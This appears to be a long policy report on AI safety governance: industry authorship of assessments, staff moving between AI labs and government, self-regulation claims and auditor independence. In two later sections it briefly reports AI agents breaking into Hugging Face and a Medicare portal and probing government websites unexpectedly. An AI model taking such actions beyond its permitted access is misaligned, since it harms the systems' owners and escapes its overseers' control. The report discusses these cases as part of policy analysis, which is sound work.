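| International AI Safety Report | No written bar | No declarations printed, only affiliations |
| UN panel | Yes | The UN; none published by July 2026 |
| EU scientific panel | No | The public |

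IARC's rules apply to non-commercial interests too. When it assessed the weedkiller glyphosate in 2015, Christopher Portier, a respected toxicologist, could attend only as an invited specialist because he worked part-time for an environmental campaign group. Monsanto, which made glyphosate, had an observer at the meeting.

The glyphosate case also shows that strict rules can exclude relevant evidence. The group of 17 experts classed the chemical as "probably carcinogenic", and Monsanto and the chemical industry then attacked IARC for years. The group's chairman knew of unpublished results from a large American study of farm workers showing no clear link with the cancer in question. The group could not use them because IARC's rules allow only public evidence. US government scientists ran the study, but the same rule excludes companies' secret data. Later that year the European Food Safety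 Authority, which does examine unpublished company studies, judged that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people.

A rule like IARC's would exclude much of the most recent evidence on AI, because developers keep many test results private. A rule like the IPCC's would allow people who know those results to take part, but would not require them to disclose them.

### Evidence that only companies publish

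A report that bars company authors can still depend on company evidence. The International AI Safety Report 2026 marks a reference as "industry-affiliated" with an asterisk if an AI company published it or if more than half its authors work for AI companies.

The report depends on companies most for facts about their own products. Of the first 21 references, which mostly document particular models, 19 have an asterisk, including the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. In the discussion of gaps in scientific understanding, such as whether safety tests predict real behaviour, 12 of 50 references have one. None of the 19 references in the discussion of what companies keep from outsiders has an asterisk.

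Two of the seven developments that open the 2026 report are also based on company evidence. One is that several companies added safeguards because their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons. The other is that attackers have used AI in real cyberattacks. The text attributes these claims to the companies' tests and analyses, which helps readers more than an asterisk in the reference list.

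The asterisk also misses some company influence. METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol would not get one because METR is a non-profit, even though OpenAI had to approve the text. A university paper that relies on a company's private data would also go unmarked. A company paper gets the same mark whether it reports a serious flaw or promotes a success. A second mark, showing whether anyone outside the company had repeated the result, would give officials more information.

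The 2025 edition shows how hard it is to handle a company's claim quickly. Writing ended on 5 December 2024. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 had far outperformed earlier models on several difficult tests, and Bengio added a note and a chart. He warned that there was no public information about what o3 could do outside tests.

One of the tests in the chart was FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI had built with OpenAI's money. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems, and Epoch disclosed this only when OpenAI announced o3. Two of the report's writers worked for Epoch. OpenAI had claimed that o3 scored about 25%, but the released version scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. The gap does not show that the first figure was false, because OpenAI had probably used a more powerful setup and Epoch used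 a newer set of problems. Still, an official who thought the chart described the released product would have been misled.

The UN panel depends on company evidence in the same way. Its members write that institutions for independent assessment of AI "remain embryonic". Tucker and colleagues say the panel relies on developers' evidence without explaining how it corrects for this. One of their examples, the estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every few months, is weak because METR produces that measure and runs the tests itself.

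### What company scientists add, and what they cost

The main argument for including company scientists is that their knowledge is current. A lab researcher among the writers could point out that a published result was out of date. But confidentiality would limit how much this helped. An OpenAI scientist on the 2025 writing team might have known about o3 in November but been unable to mention it.

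The IPCC's history offers little evidence for supporters' further expectation that companies will accept findings their own scientists helped to write. Haroon Kheshgi of ExxonMobil was a lead author of the carbon cycle chapter in the IPCC's 2001 report. In February 2001 an ExxonMobil lobbyist sent the White House a memo asking whether the IPCC's chairman, Robert Watson, could be replaced. The US government withdrew its support for Watson, and he lost the post in 2002.

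Part of the case against including company scientists is that their presence could weaken an assessment's legitimacy. Britain told the General Assembly that trust in the UN panel's independence was among the "essential ingredients" of its legitimacy, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Any government that disliked a finding could use a single undeclared shareholding as an excuse to reject it.

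Critics also fear that company scientists will soften the wording, but clear cases are rare. In 2000 an IARC group downgraded DEHP, a chemical used to soften plastics, from "possibly carcinogenic" to "not classifiable". Lorenzo Tomatis, a former director of IARC, was among those who complained that experts with industry ties had too much influence at the agency. IARC tightened its rules over the next few years, and in 2011 another group restored the earlier classification. Industry ties may not have been the reason for the downgrade, because the 2000 group also had a scientific argument that DEHP caused tumours in rats and mice by a process that did not matter in people.

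Kheshgi and Mustafa Babiker, an economist at the oil company Saudi Aramco, were lead authors of the IPCC's 2018 report on limiting warming to 1.5°C. Campaigners objected to their selection, but the report called for "rapid, far-reaching and unprecedented" changes and for almost no coal power by 2050. Each man was one of many authors on his chapter, and the IPCC later published reviewers' comments on the drafts.

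Bommasani wants NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, to develop scientific consensus on AI policy, because the Safety Report's main task is to summarise evidence. He acknowledges that industry funds the conference heavily and has people in its leadership, but believes NeurIPS could manage these conflicts of interest as it does in peer review. This is optimistic, because recusal works for single papers but not for rules that affect every company. The same problem arises with academic advisers.

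IARC's invited specialist role would suit lab researchers better. They could answer the writers' questions on the record and correct technical mistakes, then leave before the group decided what the evidence showed. Their employers would still control what they could reveal, so the role would work best alongside a legal power to demand the underlying data, such as the one the EU panel can ask the Commission to use.

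## Staff who move between AI companies and government

An AI company researcher who advises a government from outside still works for their company. Governments can instead hire such researchers, as Britain and the United States have done since 2023. People also move the other way, from government testing bodies and ministries to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Political scientists call movement between an industry and the bodies that oversee it the "revolving door".

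Researchers disagree about how the revolving door affects regulation. According to the schooling hypothesis, it builds expertise in government. Officials who have worked at a lab know what to ask and can tell when an answer is evasive. Officials who hope for a company job later have a reason to master difficult work, because companies pay well for people who understand it.

According to the capture hypothesis, officials go easy on companies that might hire them. Officials who used to work for a company may also take its assumptions for granted and share its views without expecting any reward.

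If officials are trading leniency for jobs, they should favour their likely employers in particular, and most when those employers are hiring. If companies are instead paying for expertise, they should want strict and skilled officials, and most when regulation gets tougher.

### Evidence from patents, banks and drugs

The best evidence for capture comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Its examiners decide whether to grant patents, and many later join law firms that represent inventors before the office. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) links over a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners. The office assigns applications within each technical unit more or less at random, so examiners could not simply choose strong applications from firms they liked.

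Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. An examiner who normally approved 60 of every 100 applications would have approved about 68 to 71 from a future employer. The result held after accounting for how lenient each examiner was and how successful each firm was in general.

Other tests suggest that examiners were seeking jobs. They were also 6.2% to 11% more generous to firms in the same postcode as the one that eventually hired them. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Examiners who later left for law firms favoured firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working, but examiners who stayed at the patent office did not. Patents that went to future employers later received 21% to 27% fewer citations from other inventors, which suggests that the office had lowered its standards.

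Tabakovic and Wollmann don't conclude that governments should ban such moves. Allowing them could help the office attract talented people, and the hope of a better job may make examiners work harder. The researchers cannot tell from their data whether these benefits outweigh the favouritism.

The evidence on financial regulators points more towards firms hiring them for their expertise than as a reward for leniency. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) traced the careers of American bank regulators through a large sample of CVs posted online. More regulators left for private jobs when enforcement in their state was intense, which is when banks would have had little reason to reward them for leniency. But the CVs don't record regulators' decisions, so the study can't rule out that an examiner spared a particular bank in a strict year.

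Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster (2017) found that measures of risk at American financial firms fell in the quarters after the firms hired former regulators, which suggests that the firms were paying for skill in managing risk. The hires may not have caused the fall, though, because firms that had already decided to be more careful might have hired former regulators to help. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite another finding that favours the schooling explanation, which is that law firms that defend companies against the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, tend to hire its tougher lawyers.

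Other studies count moves without examining decisions. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad (2016) followed 55 FDA reviewers who had assessed cancer and blood drugs between 2001 and 2010. Of the 26 who left the agency, 15 later worked or consulted for drug companies. An older count, cited by the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, found that former SEC staff had filed 789 notices in five years of their intent to represent companies before the agency. These figures are consistent with both hypotheses.

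*Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* found that companies appointed between 10.3% and 28.9% more former regulators after the rules that applied to them tightened substantially (by one standard deviation). The companies may have wanted help complying with the new rules or getting round them.

A literature review, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025), concludes that the revolving door's effects differ from agency to agency. One likely reason is that some officials' work is easier for others to check. Patent examiners make many small decisions alone, and their supervisors approve most of them with little scrutiny. AI testers work in teams on a few prominent models, and other testers may examine the same ones, so favouritism should be harder to hide, at least when the testers publish their results.

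On the other hand, very few companies build frontier models, so a tester who wants to keep working on them in industry has a reason to stay on good terms with every lab, whereas a patent examiner might favour one firm among hundreds.

### From the labs into government

Britain has been the most successful at recruiting from AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, worked on governance at OpenAI, and in 2025 she also became the prime minister's adviser on AI.

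The institute changed the usual civil service terms to attract such people. According to Farrell, it offers technical experts twice the normal salary by counting the cost as research and development in the capital budget, which avoids the usual limits on pay. It also hires faster through "class approvals", in which officials approve a whole category of posts at once. Its 2025 job advertisements offered up to £145,000 for the most senior technical staff, more than half of it as an allowance on top of basic salary.

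The European Union's AI Office has less to offer. Its technology specialists work on contracts that it renews yearly for up to six years. After that, they must look for another job, and the labs are among the most likely employers. If the capture hypothesis is right, that is a reason to give them permanent posts. The office advertised for a lead scientific adviser in late 2024 and had still not filled the post in April 2026. Farrell thinks the weight of the responsibility put candidates off.

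The United States also hired from the labs at first. In April 2024 Paul Christiano became head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI. He had led alignment research at OpenAI, and he gave up his seat on the trust that elects some of Anthropic's directors to take the job. VentureBeat reported that some staff had threatened to resign over his appointment because of his ties to effective altruism.

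By October 2024 the White House had reported hiring 250 AI specialists across the government, according to Lawfare. Four months later the new administration planned to dismiss 497 probationary staff at the AI institute's parent agency. Federal employees are typically on probation for their first year, when they are easier to dismiss, and most of the institute's staff were still in that period, according to Fortune (2025).

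Researchers who take public jobs can also lose them quickly, as Collin Burns did. Burns had worked at OpenAI and had been at Anthropic since December 2024. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose him to direct CAISI, but within days it replaced him with Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science.

Accounts of what happened differ. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to "move in a different direction". Mitchell's sources said the department had picked Fall while Burns was still completing the formalities. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*, the *Washington Post* reported that the White House had Burns removed after realising he had worked for Anthropic. Khanna (2026),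 a Democratic congressman, wrote to the commerce secretary that Burns had lost the job after four days.

The Commerce account does not explain why the department changed its mind so late. The *Post*'s explanation fits the timing, because the administration was then in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. Burns had no time to favour his former employer, and nobody has publicly accused him of doing so.

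Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Mills that the appointment had always been temporary, and the director of the parent agency took over as acting head. The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November it still had no permanent director, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

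In October the administration was also planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The move could give the testers more influence, but critics told the Associated Press that political appointees might change or suppress findings to please the industry. Industry can therefore influence officials through their political superiors as well as through their own job prospects.

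In June 2025 the US Army recruited four technologists as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve without asking them to leave their companies. They were Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir; and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising Thinking Machines Lab. Each was to serve about 120 hours a year.

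The Army said it would keep the four away from work that could benefit their employers. That promise is hard to keep when they advise on how soldiers should use AI, since OpenAI, Meta and Palantir all supply AI to the armed forces. The same month, the Defense Department gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. There is no evidence that Weil was involved.

### From government into the labs

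Elizabeth Kelly's case is the most similar to that of the patent examiners. As the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, she oversaw agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic let the institute test models before release, according to Insurance Journal (2025). She left in February 2025 and soon joined Anthropic to lead its work on using AI in areas such as health and education.

Nobody has shown that she favoured Anthropic. The agreements were voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, signed one too. While she ran the institute, it published only two pre-release evaluations, one of an Anthropic model and one of an OpenAI model. Tabakovic and Wollmann could detect favouritism because they had a million decisions to compare, but two evaluations are too few for outsiders to establish it or rule it out.

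Tarun Chhabra coordinated technology policy at President Biden's National Security Council and worked on limits on chip sales to China. He then became Anthropic's head of national security policy. Anthropic wants tighter limits, a view Chhabra held before he took the job. Companies can hire officials who already agree with them, and outsiders cannot tell such a hire from a reward for past favours.

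Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, took a job at OpenAI in June 2026, as Page (2026) reports in *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*. The plan favoured light regulation and faster construction of data centres, both of which suited OpenAI. Ball had argued against heavy regulation before he entered government.

Politicians who work for AI companies bring contacts more than technical knowledge. Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister, worked for Meta from 2018 to 2025. George Osborne, who was chancellor of the exchequer until 2016, joined OpenAI in December 2025 to run its dealings with foreign governments. Rishi Sunak, who as prime minister set up the body that became UK AISI, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025 and said he would give the money to charity.

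Birhane and colleagues use a French case as their example of the revolving door. Cédric O was France's minister for digital affairs until 2022 and then became an adviser to and shareholder in Mistral, the country's leading AI developer. The French magazine *Capital* reported that he had paid €176 for shares worth about €23 million by the end of 2023. France's ethics authority had told him not to lobby the government for three years, but in September 2023 the government appointed him to its committee on generative AI.

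Two months later France, Germany and Italy argued for lighter rules on general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. France had its own reasons to protect Mistral, and nobody has shown that O's advice changed its position. But the lobbying ban achieved little if the government could still ask for his views.

### What the rules require

Most rules on the revolving door restrict what people may work on. Few stop anyone from taking a job.

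| Rule | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| US conflict-of-interest law | Officials stay out of matters that affect their own shares, or a company with which they are discussing a job. | Small holdings in listed companies, and larger ones with a waiver |
| US impartiality rule | New officials normally stay out of matters to which their former employer is a party for a year. | General rules that affect the former employer along with others |
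| US post-employment law | Former officials may never represent a company to the government on a specific case or contract they handled. Senior ones may not lobby their old agency for a year. | Taking the job at once, and advising the colleagues who do the lobbying |
| UK business appointment rules | Former ministers and top officials seek advice on new jobs for two years and usually may not lobby the government during that time. | Most jobs that involve no lobbying |
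| EU staff rules | Former staff report new jobs for two years. Their institution can forbid a job linked to their last three years' work. | Any job that the institution does not forbid |

Sunak's two-year lobbying ban ran from the day he left office in July 2024, so it ended nine months after he started advising Anthropic and Microsoft. Osborne's ban had ended years before OpenAI hired him. These time limits make sense for contacts, which fade, but a former minister's standing with foreign governments can last much longer.

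Waivers can greatly weaken the American law. David Sacks received waivers that let him work on AI and cryptocurrency for the White House while keeping many of his investments. In November 2025 the *New York Times* counted 449 of his holdings as having ties to AI. His spokeswoman said that he had followed the ethics rules and that public service had cost him money. If the *Post* was right, the same administration removed Burns because of a past employer but let Sacks work on AI policy while he held stakes in the industry.

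Divestment, meaning the sale of shares that create a conflict, is a cleaner solution. The US government makes it easier by issuing certificates of divestiture, which let officials who have to sell defer capital gains tax if they reinvest the proceeds in government bonds or diversified funds within 60 days. A certificate does not help with shares that officials have not yet earned or cannot yet sell. An Anthropic employee who took a federal job in December 2026 would still have had most of her shares locked up under the terms of the company's stock-market listing.

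Secondments, in which an employer lends staff to the government, let people serve without resigning, but they still have a conflict of interest. A US scheme allows universities and non-profit organisations, but not companies, to lend staff to federal agencies. In December 2025 the US government announced a Tech Force of about 1,000 technologists on two-year terms, paid roughly $150,000 to $200,000 a year. It also invited companies, including OpenAI, to let managers take leave to serve. A manager who expects to return to OpenAI in two years still has much the same interest in the company's success as a manager who stays there.

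### What a public post costs a lab researcher

Suppose a safety researcher has spent a year at a listed AI company in the United States. She earns $400,000 a year and received shares worth $6 million that vest evenly over four years, so $1.5 million has vested and she would lose the other $4.5 million if she left. CAISSI offers her a two-year post testing models at $195,000 a year.

If she resigns, she gives up $410,000 in salary and $3 million in shares that would have vested during those two years, plus $1.5 million in shares that would have vested in the third. Her total loss is about $4.9 million, or about $3.4 million if a lab later hires her and replaces the third-year shares. She can sell the shares she already owns, and then has no financial stake in her old company. But she has a strong reason to hope that a lab will take her back on good terms, which is the concern behind the capture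 hypothesis. If the government dismisses her within days, as it did Burns, it cannot give her back the shares she gave up.

Very few people accept the loss of unvested shares. Jacob Coxon gave up his at Anthropic, but he did not leave for a public post. A government that insists on full separation will therefore recruit mainly people with little to lose, such as academics, junior staff and those whose shares have already vested.

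The company could instead put her on leave and let her shares resume vesting when she comes back. She would lose only the $410,000 in salary, and her remaining shares would vest two years later. But a new rule that cut the share price by 10% would cost her $450,000 on the unvested shares alone, more than she would earn from the government in two years. Without a waiver, federal law would also bar her from any decision that affected the company, including general rules for frontier developers, so she could not work on most AI questions.

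A third possibility is for the company to release all her shares early, so that she can sell them and join the government with no stake and no large loss. American ethics rules discourage this. If an employer makes an unusual payment of more than $10,000 after learning that someone may join the government, that person must for two years stay out of matters to which the employer is a party, unless the agency waives the rule. Two years is her whole term, though she could still test rival companies' models and help write general standards. Outsiders would reasonably ask why a company had spent $4.5 million to place one of its staff in the body that tests its products.

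Higher public pay would not solve her problem. Doubling the government salary, as Britain did for technical experts, would give her another $390,000 over two years, about 11% of the smaller loss. The same increase would matter far more to a university researcher who earns $100,000 and owns no shares. Britain's pay policy is therefore best at attracting people who have not yet joined a lab or who would have left one anyway.

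A strict cooling-off period that barred her from working for any frontier developer for two years after leaving CAISSI would cost her about another $3.8 million at her old rate of pay and vesting. The government could pay her salary during the ban for $390,000, about a tenth of that loss. A ban on joining only the companies whose models she had tested would cost her less, but Tabakovic and Wollmann found that patent examiners also favoured firms that never hired them.

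When a tester joins CAISI from an AI company, safeguards on her decisions are less burdensome than restrictions on her career. CAISI could assign her to rival companies' models in the first year, have a colleague from a different background approve each of her reports, and require her to declare any job discussion with a lab on the day it starts. Publishing the full results would let other testers repeat her work and notice if she was consistently lenient towards one company. American officials removed that check in 2026, when the centre stopped publishing its evaluations.

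## The claim that only developers can understand their models

Governments that struggle to hire and keep lab researchers could leave the technical work to the companies instead. The argument for doing so has three steps:

1. Only people with inside access and rare skills can understand a frontier model.
2. Governments have neither, and cannot get them in time.
3. Developers should therefore write the rules for their models and police themselves.

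Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made this argument in 2023. In April he said that any government response would be "clumsy" because so few officials understood the technology, according to Fortune (2023). In May he told NBC that "there's no way a non-industry person can understand what's possible". Fortune's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation* (2023) reported that he wanted the key players to agree among themselves to avoid a race to the bottom. Futurism quotes him as saying in the same interview, "There's no one in the government who could get it right."

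Schmidt had invested in AI companies, including Anthropic. He had also spent years explaining AI to officials as chair of a commission that advised Congress and the president, though he now said they could not understand it. According to MeriTalk, after the Bletchley summit that November he favoured an "IPCC-like" body to give policymakers accurate information, but such a body would be useful only if officials could understand that information.

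Other writers have made a stronger case. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, argued that public rules change much more slowly than AI does, and that governments have little money for new ways of regulating. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI when he wrote this and later co-founded Anthropic. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adds examples. Lawmakers set thresholds for advanced AI before "reasoning" models appeared, and many would have missed these models, although they were plainly among the best. The US agency that enforces controls on chip exports lacks the money and modern software it needs, even though both parties support the controls. Only developers can take main responsibility for tasks such as checking training data and watching for misuse.

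Neither Ball nor Clark and Hadfield conclude that companies should police themselves. They want private regulators that answer to governments.

### What only insiders can know

Outsiders need a company's cooperation to learn how it trained a model, how much computing power it used, what its incident reports contain, or how an unreleased model behaves, but the company can share all of this with people it does not employ. METR used OpenAI's records to work out what the company's agents had been doing during the Hugging Face attack. Within a week, UK AISI had measured Mythos Preview's skill at attacking networks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that British and American government testers have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. The developers' own understanding of their models had not been enough to catch these problems.

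People outside the AI companies hold some of the relevant knowledge. The maintainers of open-source software, for example, know it better than Anthropic does, and they often judged the bugs Claude reported to be less severe than Claude had. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the organisations using an AI model hold the information about its effects in practice, and that often nobody collects it. The same model may draft emails in one office and screen job applicants in another, and the developer may know little about either use.

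People without inside knowledge can also design good rules. Ball had not worked at a frontier developer when he proposed regulating companies instead of individual models to get round the outdated thresholds.

### Who keeps governments out

The argument's second step makes two claims, one about skill and one about access. Ball concedes in a footnote that the British and American AI institutes had, by most accounts, "staffed themselves ably". The American institute's budget is now a small fraction of its British counterpart's, so any shortage of skill there is partly the result of a political choice.

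Companies largely decide who gets access to their models. On 2 June 2026 Anthropic said that it was extending access to Mythos to another 150 organisations, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic chose all its partners, which already included big technology companies and banks. The same day President Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before a release, but companies can still refuse. Earlier drafts had said 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised the order. Three months later Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release.

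A company that refuses to give the government access to its models cannot fairly argue that it should regulate itself because the government doesn't understand them. It may have good reasons to limit access, since wider sharing makes theft easier and some outside tests have got out of control. But those reasons justify secure premises, vetted staff and penalties for leaks, which banks and drug companies already accept when regulators handle their secrets.

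Governments are partly to blame, because few have passed laws requiring access to models. The US government has also kept its arrangements secret. In September a coalition urged Trump to publish the voluntary framework under which officials review frontier models (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Until he does, outsiders cannot judge how well officials use the access they get.

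### Do developers understand their own models?

The argument also assumes that developers understand their models well enough to control them. Ball, who is sympathetic to the industry, writes that researchers "do not fully (or even, arguably mostly) understand how AI systems work".

Several events in 2026 support his view. OpenAI learned only afterwards that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare portal. In September it paused training of its latest models after agents probed US government websites in unexpected ways, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger admitted that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

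Officials would probably have been even more surprised, as a defender of self-regulation could reply, and only OpenAI had the logs that connected its agents to the attacks. But a company can police a model only if it notices when the model misbehaves, and in the Hugging Face case the victim noticed first.

Brundage and colleagues give two reasons companies misjudge their own models. Staff who work closely together may stop voicing doubts, and managers who want to release a model may press safety teams to approve it early. More technical knowledge would not solve either problem.

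Even a company that understood its models perfectly would have no special authority to decide how much risk the public should accept. Drug companies know more about their products than the FDA does, so American law requires them to give the agency their data.

### From self-policing to compulsory audits

Several arrangements lie between pure self-policing and state inspection. In the table, "by default" means that no rule provides another source of funding. Companies now generally choose and pay their own evaluators, though a few evaluators, such as METR, work without payment.

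| Arrangement | Who pays the checker | Who grants access | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | The company, which employs the checkers | The company | The company decides, though California can fine it up to $1 million for breaking its published framework |
| White House accord, September 2026 | The company, by default | The company | A board committee should see that staff fix the problem; no legal penalty |
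| Ball's private governance, proposed in 2025 | Private donors or companies | The company, by opting in | No protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse |
| California's SB 813, passed September 2026 | The company, if it asks for an evaluation | The company | No set consequence |
| Illinois's SB 315, enacted July 2026 | The company, by default | The company, which must undergo an audit from 2028 | Skipping the audit breaks state law |
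| FRONTIER AI Act, a bill in Congress since July 2026 | The company, by default | The company, which would have to undergo checks | Skipping a check would break federal law |

A safety framework is a company's own statement of which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company would then do. Anthropic's framework included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 the company dropped the pledge, which nobody outside it could enforce, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

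Anthropic had a reasonable motive for the change, because a company that stops alone may fall behind less careful rivals. But that is an argument for a rule that binds every company, which no company can impose by itself. Anthropic still delayed a training run in November, after dropping the pledge, but whether to delay was now entirely its own decision.

The White House accord of 29 September extends self-policing to a group of companies. The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it with Trump, who said that the companies "understand that they have to self-police", according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*. It is a voluntary agreement, as Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes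 its four layers of control:

- technical controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that staff fix any problems

The companies also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices, which is close to the agreement among key players that Schmidt wanted in 2023. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Each company can so pick its own auditor and tests, and officials may be unable to compare the results. The accord added little for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already promised to admit outside evaluators.

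The accord's text allows that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". For now, investors and founders at San Francisco's Tech Week have welcomed the government's restraint, according to *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by KQED. Trump called the accord "almost a constitution", but unlike a constitution, it does not bind people who later change their minds.

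Ball's plan gives companies a stronger reason to cooperate. A developer could choose oversight by a government-authorised private body. If that body confirmed that the developer met a heightened standard of care, the developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers' misuse of its models. Ball compares AI to the telephone network, where fraud victims cannot sue the phone company. He also notes that many industries with such protection are among the most heavily regulated in America. The comparison therefore supports his plan only if the private bodies are strict, because victims of misuse would lose the right to sue the developer.

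Connecticut is trying a milder version. Under a law passed in May, it can approve up to five independent verification organisations, expert bodies that check whether an AI system meets set standards. A company whose system passes can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases.

California's SB 813 lets a state agency recognise such organisations if they show expertise, independence and documented methods. But no company has to use one, so the law may improve the quality of these organisations without leading to more checks.

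From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo an annual audit of how they manage catastrophic risks. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of frontier companies, but Kalkar and colleagues list no authority that approves them. The FRONTIER AI Act would fill that gap by having the Commerce Department license assessors, who would assess the largest developers every six months. A separate discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would give licensed assessors immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Immunity might attract more assessors, but it would also give them less reason to be careful.

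Annual or half-yearly audits suit a company's general practices better than its models. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want a new review whenever a company releases a major model or has a serious incident. Anthropic, for example, announced at least four new models between April and November 2026. Brundage and colleagues also grade audits on four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level, at which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and the two highest are not yet feasible.

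Kalkar and colleagues think most of these measures concentrate too much on catastrophes and on developers. In their view, this lets developers set the agenda and neglects more common harms in workplaces and public services. They work for organisations that evaluate AI, which could gain business if the measures were broader. Their description still fits the Illinois law and the federal bills, all of which concentrate on catastrophic risk.

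### Would the checkers be captured too?

Ball's main objection to a single government regulator is that interest groups would capture it. He argues that officials who know less than the companies find it hard not to defer to them, and that this can happen through ordinary contact, without corruption. But he thinks technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that keep out competitors, and he worries at least as much that lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies could press a central regulator to restrict AI products that compete with them.

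Yew and Judge's *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) examines companies' privacy tools, evaluation frameworks and alignment techniques as "mechanisms of legal influence". A safety technique can protect the public and also give a legislator a reason not to act. In 2025, for example, OpenAI asked California to accept its signature on the EU's code of practice as compliance with state law. The techniques may still work, and a regulator might reasonably accept a good foreign standard, but this influence gives companies a motive to develop the tests on which others will judge them. Birhane and colleagues found that claims such as "regulation stifles innovation" were among the most common signs of capture in the news articles they studied.

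Ball's argument about deference also applies to his own proposal. A private regulator would also know less than the developers, and would need them as clients. Competition between private regulators could make this worse. Kalkar and colleagues note that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if the first did not give them the top rating.

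Ball foresees this race to the bottom and relies on the government to authorise and oversee the private bodies. But officials can do that only if they can tell a strict body from a lenient one, which takes much of the expertise that governments supposedly cannot acquire. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models markets for private regulators, treats them as a complement to government capacity, not a substitute for it. It also warns that badly chosen incentives could do harm.

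Ball cites the Frontier Model Forum as a private body that companies trust with sensitive information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it, which explains why companies trust it but gives the public little reason to rely on it as a check on those companies.

### Auditors who own shares

Both papers on auditing from 2026 propose rules to keep checkers independent.

| Question | Brundage and colleagues, January 2026 | Kalkar and colleagues, November 2026 |
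|---|---|---|
| Who may own shares in the company under audit? | Lead auditors may hold none directly; others must declare theirs | No evaluator may, nor may an evaluator's immediate family |
| Who pays? | Payment must not depend on the result, and the field should make progress on alternatives to payment by the company by the end of 2026 | Companies pay into a compulsory fund, and its administrator chooses and pays the evaluator |
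| May the auditor sell the company other services? | Only with strict separation from the audit | No advice or help with fixing problems |
| What if the company withholds information? | Without an adequate reason, the auditor draws an unfavourable conclusion | "Insufficient evidence" is a valid finding, and an arbitrator settles disputes |

The proposals on withheld information most directly address the claim that only developers can understand their models. If refusing access led to a bad report, a company would gain much less by withholding information from outsiders. Financial auditors already work in a similar way.

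Share ownership is the hardest problem, because many of the people best able to audit a frontier developer used to work for one. Brundage and colleagues fear that excluding every shareholder would leave too few qualified auditors, so they would let shareholders assist if they declared their holdings. They would also require people who move between companies and auditors to wait before starting work. Where a long wait would exclude too many experts, a recent employee could do a narrow technical job under someone else's direction. They acknowledge that the lead auditor might then lead in name only while the assistant did the work, and suggest that lead auditors should sign their findings.

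Kalkar and colleagues' stricter rule would exclude more people but would not make the remaining evaluators fully independent. They cite research describing "cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and lab staff, who often know one another and think alike about AI's risks.

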